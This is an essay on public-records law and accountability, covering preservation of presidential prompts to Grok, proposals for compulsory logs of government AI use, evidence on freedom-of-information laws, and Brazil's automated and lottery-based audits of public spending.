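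Two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump on 28 October 2026 (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They said that any prompts he or his staff had submitted in their official work, and the replies, belonged to the United States and that the law required him to preserve them. They were concerned that Trump had consulted an error-prone system about a military operation without consulting Congress, that he might have exposed secrets to a private company, and that Grok's designers could manipulate its advice. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. Politico quoted a White House official as saying that the administration preserves all the records the law requires.

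Raskin and Garcia could make requests but not enforce them, because Republicans controlled their committees. They may soon have that power. *Democrats ask Trump agencies to preserve records as White House disputes demands* (News Made Clear, 2026) reports that Raskin has made a similar request to government agencies ahead of the Democratic takeover of Congress, and wants them to check whether anyone has deleted records. The White House disputes his authority to make such demands.

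The lawmakers rely on the Presidential Records Act, a 1978 law that makes records of a president's official work public property. It covers material that the president or his staff "created or received" in carrying out their duties, which seems to include a typed question and its answer. But a letter from Senator Schiff and colleagues (2026) cites a Justice Department opinion of 1 April 2026, in which the department concluded that the Act was unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply" with it. Lucas (2026) reported in *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion* that a White House spokeswoman nonetheless promised a rigorous retention programme. Historians sued. Sneed reported in *Historians suing Trump administration say National Archives won’t commit* that they complained the Archives would not promise not to destroy presidential records during the case.

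In May, Judge John Bates found that the Act was probably constitutional. His order, which took effect on 26 May, binds the White House Office, the National Security Council, the US DOGE Service (the government's cost-cutting team) and the president's advisers (DRG News, 2026). They must preserve all presidential records and copy an official account on any they send by text or disappearing message. Bates declined to directly restrict the president, the vice president or the Archives, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO.

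The government appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* describes a hearing on 16 October at which the appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his papers would end. The case could go on to the Supreme Court, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). The appeals court had apparently not ruled by early December, so the Act remains in force. A court order requires the president's aides to obey the Act, but it does not directly bind the man who asked Grok the questions.

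Even if a president's records are preserved, the public generally cannot request them under the Act until five years after he leaves office. And if the December session ran on Musk's account, his company may have the only copy.

### What these laws miss

Freedom of information laws cover public bodies, so they do not apply to a chief executive who directs a company's AI agents. Directors and shareholders have separate rights to company records. Courts can also order parties to disclose prompts in a lawsuit. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a case in which a party planned to rely on an investigation it had carried out with AI. The court ordered it to produce every prompt and output, including the unsuccessful attempts, so that its opponent could cross-examine witnesses properly. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts Privilege and Discovery*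 (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal court in Connecticut ordered disclosure of the prompts an expert witness had used to narrow down documents. Courts can also protect prompts from disclosure, as one did for a litigant who wrote them while preparing her own case. Someone has to sue before a court can order disclosure, and by then the harm has usually happened.

Financial firms are a partial exception, because regulators require them to keep business communications. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced $63.1 million in penalties against 12 firms whose staff had used unapproved channels, as Mondaq reports. None of those cases involved AI, but they show that a legislature can require private companies to keep records and that a regulator can enforce the requirement.

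Records of classified use are harder to obtain. American law exempts properly classified information from release, and Britain has broad exemptions for its intelligence services. Raskin and Garcia's letter cites two military incidents in which officials reportedly relied too much on AI: a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, and a strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children. For both, the lawmakers relied on press investigations by CNN and Bloomberg. A government can still keep prompts that are secret, but only overseers with security clearance could read them.

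If a contract forbids the AI company to retain data, even an agency willing to release records may have none. If the company keeps the data, the agency may not be able to search it. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center raised this doubt in *FedScoop* (2024) about a clause on OpenAI's services for the Department of Homeland Security, which referred to the company's own record management and storage. Jones Walker, a law firm, warns that under some vendors' terms, customers cannot retrieve their prompts and logs.

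Indiana's rule and the Kyle decision both extend to personal accounts, but someone has to know that the account exists. Lawmakers sometimes go directly to the platform. In October 2025, Subramanyam and Garcia asked the heads of Truth Social and X to retain the administration's private messages, according to *Congressman Suhas Subramanyam and Ranking Member Robert Garcia Investigate Trump Administration’s* (Office of Congressman Suhas Subramanyam, 2025). A company can ignore such a letter unless a subpoena or court order follows.

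### Making logs compulsory

Most of these gaps arise before anyone requests records, which is a reason to adopt the compulsory logs that Forethought proposes. A useful log would need to include more than the prompt. Jones Walker expects regulators and courts to ask organisations which system and version they used, what information it received, what it produced, who reviewed the result and what action followed. For an agent, the log should also include each step it took, since a vague instruction such as "clear the backlog" could lead to lawful or unlawful decisions.

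Governments have automated record-keeping before. The White House began automatically archiving its email in 1994, according to a former National Archives litigation director's court declaration, published by the watchdog group CREW (2026). Automatic capture takes the choice of what to save away from officials, but the executive can switch it off. Truthout's *Open Records Advocates Alarmed as DHS Abandons Text Archiving Software* reports that the Department of Homeland Security stopped using software to capture staff messages and told employees to take screenshots instead.

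A logging law would therefore work better if someone outside the principal's control held a copy of the log. If the log is too sensitive to share, an agency could instead send an auditor a short code calculated from its contents each day. The auditor could learn nothing about the prompts from the code, but if anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the log would no longer match it. This method cannot detect conversations that were never logged.

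The difficulty with Forethought's automatic alerts is deciding what counts as suspicious behaviour by an AI system. If a ministry's agents handle 50,000 tasks a day and one task in a thousand sets off a false alarm, a committee would receive 50 false alerts daily. A simpler alert would report only that someone had switched off logging or moved work to a system without it. Such events should be much rarer, and the committee could ask for an explanation without first reading any private conversation.

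### Privacy, candour and security

Complete logs would contain a great deal about people who hold no power. A caseworker's prompts may include an applicant's medical history, and employees ask chatbots about their own lives. Privacy rules often favour deleting such data, while litigation may require an organisation to keep it. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) tells personnel to minimise the data they collect and to write prompts that avoid disclosing sensitive information. Managers could also use the logs to watch their staff, including anyone thinking of reporting wrongdoing. A law could reduce these dangers by requiring full logs for senior officials and powerful agents, and more limited records of routine clerical use.

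One argument against disclosure is that officials think better when they can test bad ideas in private. Exemptions for deliberation exist partly so that advisers will speak frankly. A chatbot does not need that protection, but the person using it might. A minister who asks whether she could ignore a court ruling, and then decides against it, has done nothing wrong, but her prompt would make a damaging headline. This is a good reason not to publish prompts immediately, but a weak reason to destroy them. An auditor or committee could read them in confidence, and the public could see them years later. Some officials would still move their frankest questions to a personal account, so confidentiality would only partly solve the problem.

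Foreign spies would also want to steal a central archive of everything a government asks its AI. Each additional copy increases the risk, which for military systems may justify keeping the only full log on a classified network and having inspectors read it there. The risk is a weaker argument against logging in general, because officials who use commercial chatbots have already sent their questions to an outside company, and a government that does not record those questions cannot work out what it has exposed.

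Search logs can also reveal what overseers are looking for. In February 2026 three House Democrats demanded that the Justice Department stop tracking lawmakers' searches of its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Representative Pramila Jayapal accused the attorney general of spying on her search history, according to ABC News' *Key House Democrats demand Bondi cease tracking Epstein files search history* (2026). If a committee searches a ministry's prompts with a tool the ministry runs, the minister can learn what the committee suspects before the search is finished. To prevent this, the committee would need its own copy of the records, or a system whose search logs the ministry cannot read.

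## What freedom of information laws have achieved

Whether a chatbot session counts as a record matters only if a right to see records changes how rulers behave. Freedom of information laws are the longest-running test of whether it does. The United States passed its law in 1966, Britain's and India's took effect in 2005, and about 90 countries had one when Vadlamannati and Cooray studied them in *Evaluating the Effects of the Freedom of Information Laws* (2017). There is reasonable evidence that these laws discipline clerks and local officials, but much weaker evidence that they discipline ministers and presidents.

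### From request to court

American agencies and British authorities normally have 20 working days to answer a request. Staff first work out what the requester wants, and may write back to ask. They then search for documents, sometimes in several offices, and consult any other agency whose papers turn up. Next they read the documents and black out whatever an exemption covers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press* notes that the American law has nine exemptions. In America, a requester who disagrees with the result can appeal to the agency and then sue. In Britain, she can ask for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner, and finally go to a tribunal.

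Any of these steps can add months. In August 2018 the journalist Jenna Corderoy asked the Cabinet Office for lists circulated by its Clearing House, a unit that advised departments on how to answer requests. The lists named journalists and campaigners who had made requests. The Cabinet Office refused, and Corderoy told a UK Parliament committee that its internal review then took eight months. The case went to a tribunal, where the government lost. Civil Service World's *‘Wholesale undermining of transparency’* reports that the judge found a "profound lack of transparency" in how the unit worked. When a case takes years, the minister concerned may have left office before the requester wins, and the victory is then of little use against them.

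Delay can also lead to a request being closed without an answer. In August 2025 the US Energy Department sought to close old requests in bulk, telling everyone who had filed before October 2024 to email if they were still interested, according to a news round-up, Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025).

### Volume, backlog and release

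The latest American figures are in the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), and the British ones are in the government's quarterly *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026).

| | US federal agencies, year to September 2025 | UK central government, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,707,197 | 20,592 |
| Change on a year earlier | up 14% | down 10% |
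| Late or unfinished | 339,671 past the legal time limit, up 27% | 1,602 not yet processed; 11% of responses late |
| Released in full | 9.5% of all requests closed | 37% of requests that could be decided |

The fall in British freedom of information requests is mostly due to fewer requests for old military service files at the National Archives. Requests to the main departments rose slightly.

American agencies closed 9 per cent more requests than the year before, with 14 per cent fewer staff. They still received about 72,000 more than they closed, and the backlog grew by almost exactly that number. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report* (2026) notes that many experienced staff had left the government. The share of requests that agencies granted in full fell from 16 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024, according to the Brechner Center's *FOIA requests, denials,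 backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* (2025).

The two release rates in the table have different denominators. A fairer comparison counts only requests that officials settled by releasing the material or applying an exemption. On that basis, Britain released everything in about half of cases and the United States in about a fifth. But American agencies mostly handle files about individuals, and privacy exemptions made up 61 per cent of all the exemptions they cited. A release may therefore count as partial only because an immigration officer's name was removed from somebody's file, so the rate of full release is a poor measure of how well the law exposes senior officials' decisions.

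### Why convictions can rise when corruption falls

The best evidence that access to government records deters wrongdoing comes from American states, which have their own freedom of information laws. Cordis and Warren (2014), in *Sunshine as disinfectant*, compared corruption convictions of state and local officials before and after a state replaced a weak law with a strong one. Twelve states did so during the study period, from New Hampshire in 1987 to Pennsylvania in 2003, according to CT by the Numbers' *Strong Freedom-of-Information Laws Reduce Government Corruption About 20 Percent, Study Finds* (2014). Conviction rates roughly doubled after the change and then declined. Cordis and Warren attribute the doubling to better detection and the decline to officials committing about 20 per cent fewer corrupt acts.

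The number of convictions is the number of corrupt acts multiplied by the chance that each one ends in a conviction. Suppose officials commit 100 corrupt acts a year and one in ten leads to a conviction, giving 10 convictions. A stronger law doubles the chance to one in five, which raises convictions to 20. Officials notice and commit only 80 corrupt acts the next year, leading to 16 convictions. Corruption has fallen by 20 per cent, yet convictions are 60 per cent higher than before the law. Anyone who compared only the convictions in the first and last years would conclude that the law had done nothing or had made corruption worse.

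Cordis and Warren separate the two effects by their timing, since detection can improve at once while officials take longer to adjust. But other things could produce the same pattern. Legislatures often strengthen these laws after a scandal, and convictions from the scandal would rise and then fall even without a new law. Convictions of federal officials, whom the state laws do not cover, did not change. That makes a general crackdown by prosecutors an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a scandal confined to state government. Officials might also have learned to hide corruption better, which would reduce convictions even if corruption did not fall.

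The effects were larger for local officials, in states with more intense media coverage, and where the law imposed strong liabilities on officials who broke it. Posner-Ferdman and Cuillier (2025), in *Dark deserts*, similarly found that states with fewer newspapers for their size comply worse with their records laws. Both results fit the idea that a right to records does little until someone uses it, though neither proves that reporters cause the difference.

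### The cross-country evidence

However, a comparison of 128 countries from 1984 to 2003 found no significant overall link between adopting a freedom of information law and later changes in perceived corruption. Among developing countries, perceived corruption got worse after adoption. The study is apparently *Freedom of information acts and public sector corruption* (Escaleras, Lin and Register, 2010), and Global Anticorruption Blog describes it in a review of the evidence, *Is Sunlight Really a Good Disinfectant?* (2016).

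These studies rely on indexes of how corrupt a country seems to experts and business people, and a law that exposes scandals can make a country look more corrupt even as corruption falls. Vadlamannati and Cooray, using data on 132 countries from 1990 to 2011, also found that perceived corruption rose after countries adopted these laws, and they attribute the rise to more detection.

That explanation is plausible, but if a fall in perceived corruption shows that the law works and a rise shows that it detects more, no result could count against the law. The explanation is testable only if it also predicts that the rise will fade, as convictions did in the American states. Another study in the blog's review offers some support, since the increase it found was most marked in the first four years. A 2011 paper from Norway's aid agency found that corruption scores improved after adoption, but Global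 Anticorruption Blog points out that the paper controlled only for human development. The blogger began the review as a believer in these laws and ended it less sure, which seems reasonable.

### Ration cards in Delhi

Peisakhin and Pinto avoided the problem of measuring corruption by running an experiment, reported in *Is transparency an effective anti‐corruption strategy?* (Peisakhin and Pinto, 2010). They recruited about 100 slum dwellers in New Delhi who were entitled to a ration card for cheap food. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Shine a light* describes the four groups. The first only applied for the card. The second added a letter of support from a local charity, and the third paid a middleman $20 to bribe officials. The fourth applied and then filed a 25-cent request under India's Right to Information Act, asking about the status of the application and the usual waiting time.

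Within a year, 94 per cent of applicants who paid bribes and 94 per cent of those who filed information requests had a card, compared with 21 per cent of the rest. The median wait was 82 days with a bribe, 120 with a request and 343 for people who did nothing extra, according to *Using RTI Rivals Bribery in Fighting Bureaucracy* (2011). Applicants filed their requests days or weeks after applying, which partly explains why they waited longer than those who paid bribes. The charity's letter gave applicants almost no help.

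Each group had only about 25 people, but the difference between 94 and 21 per cent is too large to be luck. Peisakhin (2012), in *Transparency and Corruption*, repeated the test with voter registration and included middle-class applicants. Poor applicants waited 164 days if they filed an information request and 140 if they paid a bribe, while people who did neither waited more than 300.

Neither study could establish why the requests worked. The requests exposed no wrongdoing, so they most likely worked because a clerk who received one might have to explain the delay in writing. In the terms used earlier, this is answerability more than scrutiny. A clerk also has little to lose by giving in, while a minister who has given an unlawful order has far more to lose by answering and has better lawyers to help resist the request.

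### Ministers and their telephones

Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010), in *The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government*, studied people closer to the top of government. They interviewed British officials, requesters and journalists, and examined press stories and individual cases. Worthy and Hazell, in *Disruptive or beneficial?*, later summarised this work together with studies of local government and Parliament, and judged that the Act had made government more transparent and accountable but had not increased public participation, understanding of decisions or trust.

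They also looked hard for a "chilling effect", in which officials stop writing things down for fear of disclosure, and found none. But they found no significant effect on government decisions either. These findings should reassure people who worry that openness paralyses government, but disappoint those who hope that openness restrains it. However, interviews are weak evidence of this, because an official may not know, or admit, that the prospect of disclosure changed her mind.

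Worthy has since qualified the finding about the chilling effect in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* (Worthy, 2025). Civil servants still seem unaffected, and those he spoke to thought a missing record would get them into more trouble than an embarrassing one. Senior politicians are affected, however. An inquiry in Northern Ireland revealed that people had deliberately kept no records of some meetings about a renewable heating scheme, to frustrate requests. The Welsh politician Vaughan Gething told colleagues in a group chat that he was deleting its messages because a request could capture them.

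The law seems to constrain officials less as their rank rises. This seriously limits its use for checking principals who command AI, since they are most able to choose which systems they type into.

### Who files the requests

Critics of the American law argue that few people use it to check the government. *FOIA, Inc* (Kwoka, 2016) used data from six federal agencies to show that businesses dominate the requests at some of them. Some companies do nothing but obtain federal records and resell them. Kwoka's *Testimony on Fees* (2022) put the commercial share at 69 per cent at the Securities and Exchange Commission and 79 per cent at the Environmental Protection Agency. It also estimated that 54 per cent of all federal requests came from people seeking their own immigration files. Journalists make fewer than 3 per cent, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

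The legal scholar David Pozen objects on more political grounds. He writes that the law's early champions expected exposure to make the regulatory state more effective and responsive. He thinks the law now burdens the agencies that regulate business much more than the security agencies, which can keep most of what matters secret. Kwoka's figures support his point about the burden on regulators. A regulator has to spend staff time answering requests from the companies it regulates, and fees recover less than half a per cent of the whole system's cost, which was $661 million in 2025.

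The second half is harder to test. Reporters do seek records from the security agencies, making 30 per cent of the requests to the office of the defence secretary and 21 per cent of those to the Secret Service. The exemption for classified material accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the exemptions agencies used in 2025. But an agency can conceal an entire programme by citing it once, and people may not request records they know they will not get.

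Defenders can reply that the number of requests is a poor measure of their value. Requests helped to trigger the scandal over British MPs' expenses in 2009, after which several politicians resigned or stood down. Worthy and Hazell recount that requests led an entire parish council to resign in 2012. Requests from data resellers don't make these results less valuable, though they take up staff time that might have gone to other requests. Nonprofit groups also pursue their requests further than most people do. According to Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that itself defends such requesters, nonprofits and universities file about 12 per cent of US federal requests, but by one judge's count nonprofits brought 56 per cent of the lawsuits in 2018.

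People's requests for their own records can also be a check. Someone who obtains her immigration file may find that an official based a decision against her on a mistake. If AI agents draft such decisions, many people could compare their files and uncover an instruction that no single file shows.

Kwoka would make agencies publish the records that people routinely ask for, rather than restrict commercial requests. This would leave staff more time for requests that serve oversight. Her proposal answers the complaint about wasted effort but does little about Pozen's complaint, because no security agency will publish its most important decisions without being asked. Worthy's examples of recent British disclosures don't include the Ministry of Defence's secret information, though they do include its guide to protecting such information.

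### AI on both sides of the counter

Freedom of information requests to British government departments rose by 21 per cent in 2025, to 46,545. *Asking for more* (2026), by an author who trains people to use the Freedom of Information Act, suggests that AI is probably one cause, as does Worthy's continuing research on local councils. People who ask a chatbot about a dispute with the state may learn that they can request records, and the chatbot will offer to draft the letter. This helps people who did not know their rights, but the drafts tend to be long and to ask for the same thing several times. Authorities have made similar complaints to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which tells them that using AI does not in itself make a request invalid. Local Government Lawyer reports that the ICO received more than 10,000 complaints about freedom of information in 2025/26, over 40 per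 cent more than the year before.

AI makes requests easier to write, but agencies still have to answer them. If American requests grew by another 14 per cent, agencies would have to close nearly a fifth more than they did in 2025 just to stop the backlog growing. They are unlikely to manage that without automation or many more staff.

The ICO suggests that authorities use AI to sort incoming requests, search more of their records in less time, draft replies and find material worth publishing before anyone asks. Faster searching could matter a great deal in Britain, where departments refused 2,196 requests because of cost in the first quarter of 2026, about 15 per cent of those they could decide. Many of these requests might fit within the cost limit if a search took minutes. But the government has reportedly discussed lowering the limit, which could cancel the gain.

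Using AI for redaction is riskier, and the ICO warns that staff would need to be confident that a tool was not withholding information improperly. Existing decisions are also poor training data. When requesters asked British authorities to reconsider a refusal, 28 per cent of the reviews overturned it at least in part. *Asking for more* attributes excessive withholding to incentives, because an official can get into trouble for releasing too much but rarely for releasing too little. A tool trained on those decisions would repeat the same excessive caution on every page it redacted.

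The department would also control the search. A faithful AI system searches where it is told to, so a minister's office could exclude a folder of embarrassing documents and truthfully report that the search found nothing. The requester could not detect the exclusion from the reply. The ICO or a tribunal could detect it if the department had to keep the search instructions and hand them over on appeal.

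## Turning records into findings: automated audits of public spending in Brazil

Freedom of information requests usually produce records one case at a time. Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, publishes its members' expense claims online without being asked, and the tax authority publishes details of the companies that issued the receipts. The federal government also publishes much of what it plans to buy. Overseers and citizens in Brazil therefore often have the records already, but find it hard to spot the wrongdoing in them.

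### From a receipt to a finding

Suppose a deputy claims a refund for a restaurant meal. Checking the claim with an audit tool takes six steps.

1. Collect the records. The tool downloads the claim along with all the others that the Chamber has published.
2. Clean and link them. People type dates and company names inconsistently, so the tool puts them into a standard form and uses the restaurant's tax number to find it in the company register. Individuals are harder to match than companies. Odilla and Veloso (2024), in *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption*, report that activists lacked the data to tell namesakes apart or to work out who was related to whom.
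3. Flag anomalies. Some tests apply a written rule, such as the Chamber's ban on refunds for alcohol. Others compare the claim with what is normal, such as the usual price of a meal. A breach of a written rule is easier to explain to the deputy, but a tool that tests only for such breaches will miss any scheme that the rules do not cover.
4. Have a person verify the alert. She opens the receipt and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a misplaced decimal point.
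5. Report it to someone who can demand repayment, to the public, or to both.
6. Follow up. Someone records whether the deputy repaid the money or explained the claim, and the tool's developers correct or remove tests that keep producing false alarms.

Software handles most of the first three steps, and people handle most of the last three. The Brazilian projects had much more trouble with the last three steps than with the software.

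### Rosie and the deputies' expenses

In 2016 three friends with computing skills started Operação Serenata de Amor ("Operation Love Serenade"). They named it after a Brazilian chocolate, alluding to a Swedish scandal in which a politician had bought Toblerone on her party's credit card. Through crowdfunding, 1,286 donors gave about 30 per cent more than the goal of R$61,280 (then about $17,000). They used the money to pay eight people for three months to build a program called Rosie.

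Deputies can claim refunds for meals, fuel, car hire and other work expenses. In 2021 the monthly limit was between R$30,788 and R$45,612, depending on the deputy's state. Rosie combined the published claims with the tax authority's company data, and used commercial sites such as Yelp and Foursquare to estimate distances and typical prices. It flagged receipts that listed beer or wine, receipts for more than one full meal (deputies may not claim for other people's food), unusually large sums and payments to companies that were no longer active. The team left out the Senate, whose written rules on expenses were less clear. Audits of a minister's instructions to her AI agents will face the same limit, since a program can test an instruction only against a precisely written rule.

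Rosie flagged more than 3,000 claims in three months. In January 2017 volunteers spent five days checking flagged claims one by one. The volunteers then sent the Chamber 587 requests under Brazil's access to information law, questioning 971 refunds, according to Odilla and Veloso. Another published count is 629 refunds to 216 deputies. The volunteers received 62 answers. The requests overwhelmed the small department that checks refunds by hand, and it began sending standard replies that told the group to ask the deputies themselves.

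The group turned to the federal audit court and prosecutors and learned that an official procedure generally required a loss of at least R$10,000 or R$76,000, depending on the type of case. Most meals cost far less. One deputy, who repaid the money, had claimed R$727 for 13 meals in a single day, and even that was well below either threshold.

One of the founders then created a Twitter account on which Rosie posted each suspicious claim with the deputy's name. This broke the group's own rule against naming anyone before the Chamber had dealt with its questions, and some members objected. But some politicians responded immediately and repaid what they owed, which had rarely happened after the formal requests. Odilla and Veloso describe individual repayments but give no total for Serenata.

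They do give one for a similar group, Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS), which itself calculates that politicians have repaid R$6.22 million because of its audits. OPS also uses bots, but its founder deliberately leaves much of the checking to people. In its first operation, in 2013, volunteers visited and photographed the addresses of companies that politicians had hired, to see whether the companies existed. The figure doesn't allow a fair comparison between people and software, because OPS started three years earlier and also investigates state assemblies and municipalities.

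Serenata slowed down for several reasons. By July 2021 it had 155 regular donors, who covered only 62 per cent of the R$4,500 a month it needed. The founders had left after Open Knowledge Brasil, a larger civic organisation, took over the project in 2018 and prioritised a search engine for municipal gazettes. Volunteer programmers were easy to find, but some mainly wanted a contribution to show employers. Twitter's rules on automated accounts also stopped Rosie from tagging deputies, and fewer people responded to its posts.

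Rosie stopped posting on 10 November 2022, and few of its nearly 40,000 followers seemed to notice. A volunteer had fixed a similar stoppage the year before, but this time the account had still not resumed posting by October 2023, and nobody appears to have announced a revival since. Odilla's *From concerned citizens to civic bots* quotes a 2016 assessment that many anti-corruption tools go largely dormant after their launch.

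### Alice and the tenders

Two federal bodies audit much larger sums with a tool called Alice, a Portuguese acronym for "analyser of tenders, contracts and notices". The comptroller general's office (CGU) audits the executive from within, and the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) audits federal spending on behalf of Congress. The CGU created Alice in 2015 and shared the code with the TCU the following year.

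Alice checks a tender before the government signs the contract. An auditor who confirms a problem at that stage can ask the purchasing office to correct the notice, which is much easier than recovering money from a contractor who has already spent it.

*ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes how the CGU's version works. Each morning it collects notices from the main public purchasing sites and the official gazette and runs 37 automated tests on them. Some tests search the text for conditions that restrict competition. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), by Ferraz and Finan, gives an example of such conditions from the town of Caculé, where bidders for a sports complex had to have R$100,000 in capital and a particular quality certificate. Only one company qualified, and it had paid kickbacks to the mayor. Other tests look up bidders in government databases, including lists of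 companies banned from public contracts. Another compares prices with those the government has paid before.

Alice processes about 500 tenders a day, for an office with 1,157 audit staff. It opens an audit task automatically for the most serious alerts and emails the rest to more than 900 users in 312 organisations, some of which the CGU audits. Borges and colleagues, who work at the CGU, report that an audit prompted by an alert can take as little as eight days, while a conventional audit takes 400 on average. The comparison overstates the time Alice saves, because checking one tender is a smaller job than auditing a whole programme, but eight days may be quick enough to stop a bad contract.

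Between 2019 and 2023, Alice flagged tenders worth more than R$11.7 billion, according to the CGU. That total includes tenders that turned out to be fine, so it is a poor measure of how much the government saved. Nova Lei Licitação, a website on procurement law, reports cases including a tender for half-litre bottles of water at R$147.65 each and a road project whose reference price fell by about R$100 million after an analysis prompted by alerts. In the state of Goiás, alerts led to the suspension of two construction tenders.

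*ALICE360*, by Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues, describes a version the TCU has since developed that uses language models. Every night the system collects new purchases from the national procurement portal, and a language model extracts the description of each item from the original documents. The system then searches past purchases for similar items, and a language model checks that they are comparable. Finally, a statistical test shows whether the new price is unusually high. If the system finds fewer than three comparable items, it reports that the result is inconclusive. It lists the purchases it used, so an auditor can check the comparison.

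Public bodies published purchases worth about R$591 billion on the portal in the year to July 2024. Mendonça and colleagues estimate that the new system could flag about R$133 billion of this as showing signs of risk. That would narrow the search but still leave more than a fifth of the total to check. The TCU had tested the system with a small group of auditors and planned to measure false alarms and the time staff spend on alerts once it ran nightly.

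### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a tool examines 100,000 expense claims, of which 1 per cent are irregular. It catches 90 per cent of the irregular claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. That makes 900 true alarms from the 1,000 irregular claims and 4,950 false alarms from the 99,000 proper ones. The tool's precision, the share of flagged claims that are irregular, is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15 per cent.

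In general,

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of all claims that are irregular), d is the share of irregular claims that the tool catches, and f is the share of proper claims that it wrongly flags. The table changes one of these at a time.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Tool catches every irregular claim | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
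| Tool wrongly flags 1% of proper claims, not 5% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 5% of claims are irregular, not 1% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |

Catching more of the irregular claims hardly improves precision. Reducing false alarms, or using the tool on a group of claims where irregularities are more common, improves it much more.

The original tool is still well worth having if people check its alerts. If each check takes half an hour, 5,850 alerts take 2,925 hours, or about a year's work for two people. Checking all 100,000 claims would take more than 30 people. The reviewers would find an irregular claim in about every sixth or seventh alert, instead of one in every hundred claims. But an office without two people to spare would build up a backlog in which the genuine cases were hard to find. A developer of Brazilian audit tools told a researcher that TCU auditors had complained of inboxes full of Alice's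 messages, and that the court lacked the staff to check every alert.

Publishing the alerts unchecked would be far worse, because there would be five or six false accusations for every true one. The Chamber has 513 deputies, so each would face nearly ten false accusations on average, and voters could learn almost nothing from seeing a deputy on the list. If reviewers instead confirmed 95 per cent of the true alerts and mistakenly confirmed 2 per cent of the false ones, there would be 855 true findings and 99 false ones, a precision of about 90 per cent. Those 99 false findings are a good reason to ask deputies for an explanation before naming them.

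Rosie's Twitter account should have named deputies only after their suspicious claims were verified. Instead, its posts named them while asking the public to help with the verification. Few people replied, so many deputies presumably stayed under suspicion without anyone establishing whether they had done anything wrong.

Developers often report accuracy, the share of all cases that a tool classifies correctly, but this can hide a high share of false alerts. The tool in the example is right about 95 per cent of claims even though 85 per cent of its alerts are wrong. A tool that never flagged any of those claims would be 99 per cent accurate. Alice's accuracy was 88 per cent in its test phase and 74 per cent in a later check, but neither figure measures how many of its alerts were real. The pilot of the TCU's new system measured precision, at 94 per cent in a limited sample, but only for finding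 comparable items. A tool can match two purchases correctly without either being corrupt.

Overseers who search the logs of AI agents may face a much lower base rate. If five of the 50,000 tasks that a ministry's agents handle in a day result from improper instructions, a tool with the same error rates would catch four or five and raise about 2,500 false alarms. They would do better to examine only the tasks that could do serious harm, or to look for groups of related alerts, because an instruction that affects hundreds of cases should leave similar traces in many of them.

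### Auditing by lottery

Brazil has also chosen whom to audit by lottery, which allowed economists to measure the effects with unusual confidence. In 2003 the CGU began drawing municipalities in public alongside the national lottery. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for one or two weeks to check how the mayor's administration had spent federal money. They read the accounts and inspected the schools and roads the money was supposed to have built. In São Francisco do Conde, they found that the municipality had paid R$5 million for a road worth about R$1 million, and that the contractor had paid another company R$1.8 million to build it. It later emerged that the contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment. A program that read only tender notices would have missed most of these findings.

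The CGU sent each report to prosecutors, the TCU and the municipal legislature, and released a summary to the media. Ferraz and Finan studied how voters responded to these findings in the October 2004 elections, comparing 205 first-term mayors whose audits came out before the vote with 168 whose municipalities the lottery selected later. On average, mayors in the first group won re-election 3.6 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be chance.

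The average combined losses for more corrupt mayors with gains for clean ones. Among mayors with two corruption violations, a report published before the vote reduced the chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, from a base of about 41 per cent. With three violations, the drop was almost 14 points. Local radio strengthened both effects. In places with one station, a report of two violations lowered a mayor's chance by 11 points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished only mayors who were more corrupt than they had assumed.

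The lottery did not determine how corrupt a mayor was or whether the town had a radio station, so other differences between towns might explain part of these results. The results held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for many such differences, including education and political competition. They had no direct evidence that voters knew about the reports, though newspapers described candidates using them in their campaigns. Trials of voter information in other countries have often found weaker effects.

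The later study, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016; journal version 2018), tested whether an audit makes later administrations more honest. By February 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so it had audited some more than once. Among the municipalities drawn in each lottery, the economists compared those the CGU had audited before with those it was auditing for the first time. Because both groups were selected at random, the earlier audit probably caused any difference between them.

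Auditors found about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before. Mismanagement, such as badly stored medicines or incomplete paperwork, did not change significantly. This suggests that the audits discouraged theft but did little to make administrators more competent. Avis and colleagues also tested whether mayors had learned to hide corruption better and found no evidence that they had.

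Audits also reduced corruption in neighbouring municipalities where local media could spread the news. For each neighbouring municipality that the CGU had audited, corruption fell by 7.5 per cent in places with a local AM radio station and by 10.4 per cent in places with local television. Places without local media showed no such effect. A blog reported that after police arrested one mayor over an audit's findings, people saw a nearby mayor leave in a small plane, afraid that he would be next.

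The economists estimate that the combined saving was about R$567,000 a year for each municipality. The figure is rough because it assumes that the money stolen falls in proportion to the number of corrupt acts.

### Legal risk or lost votes

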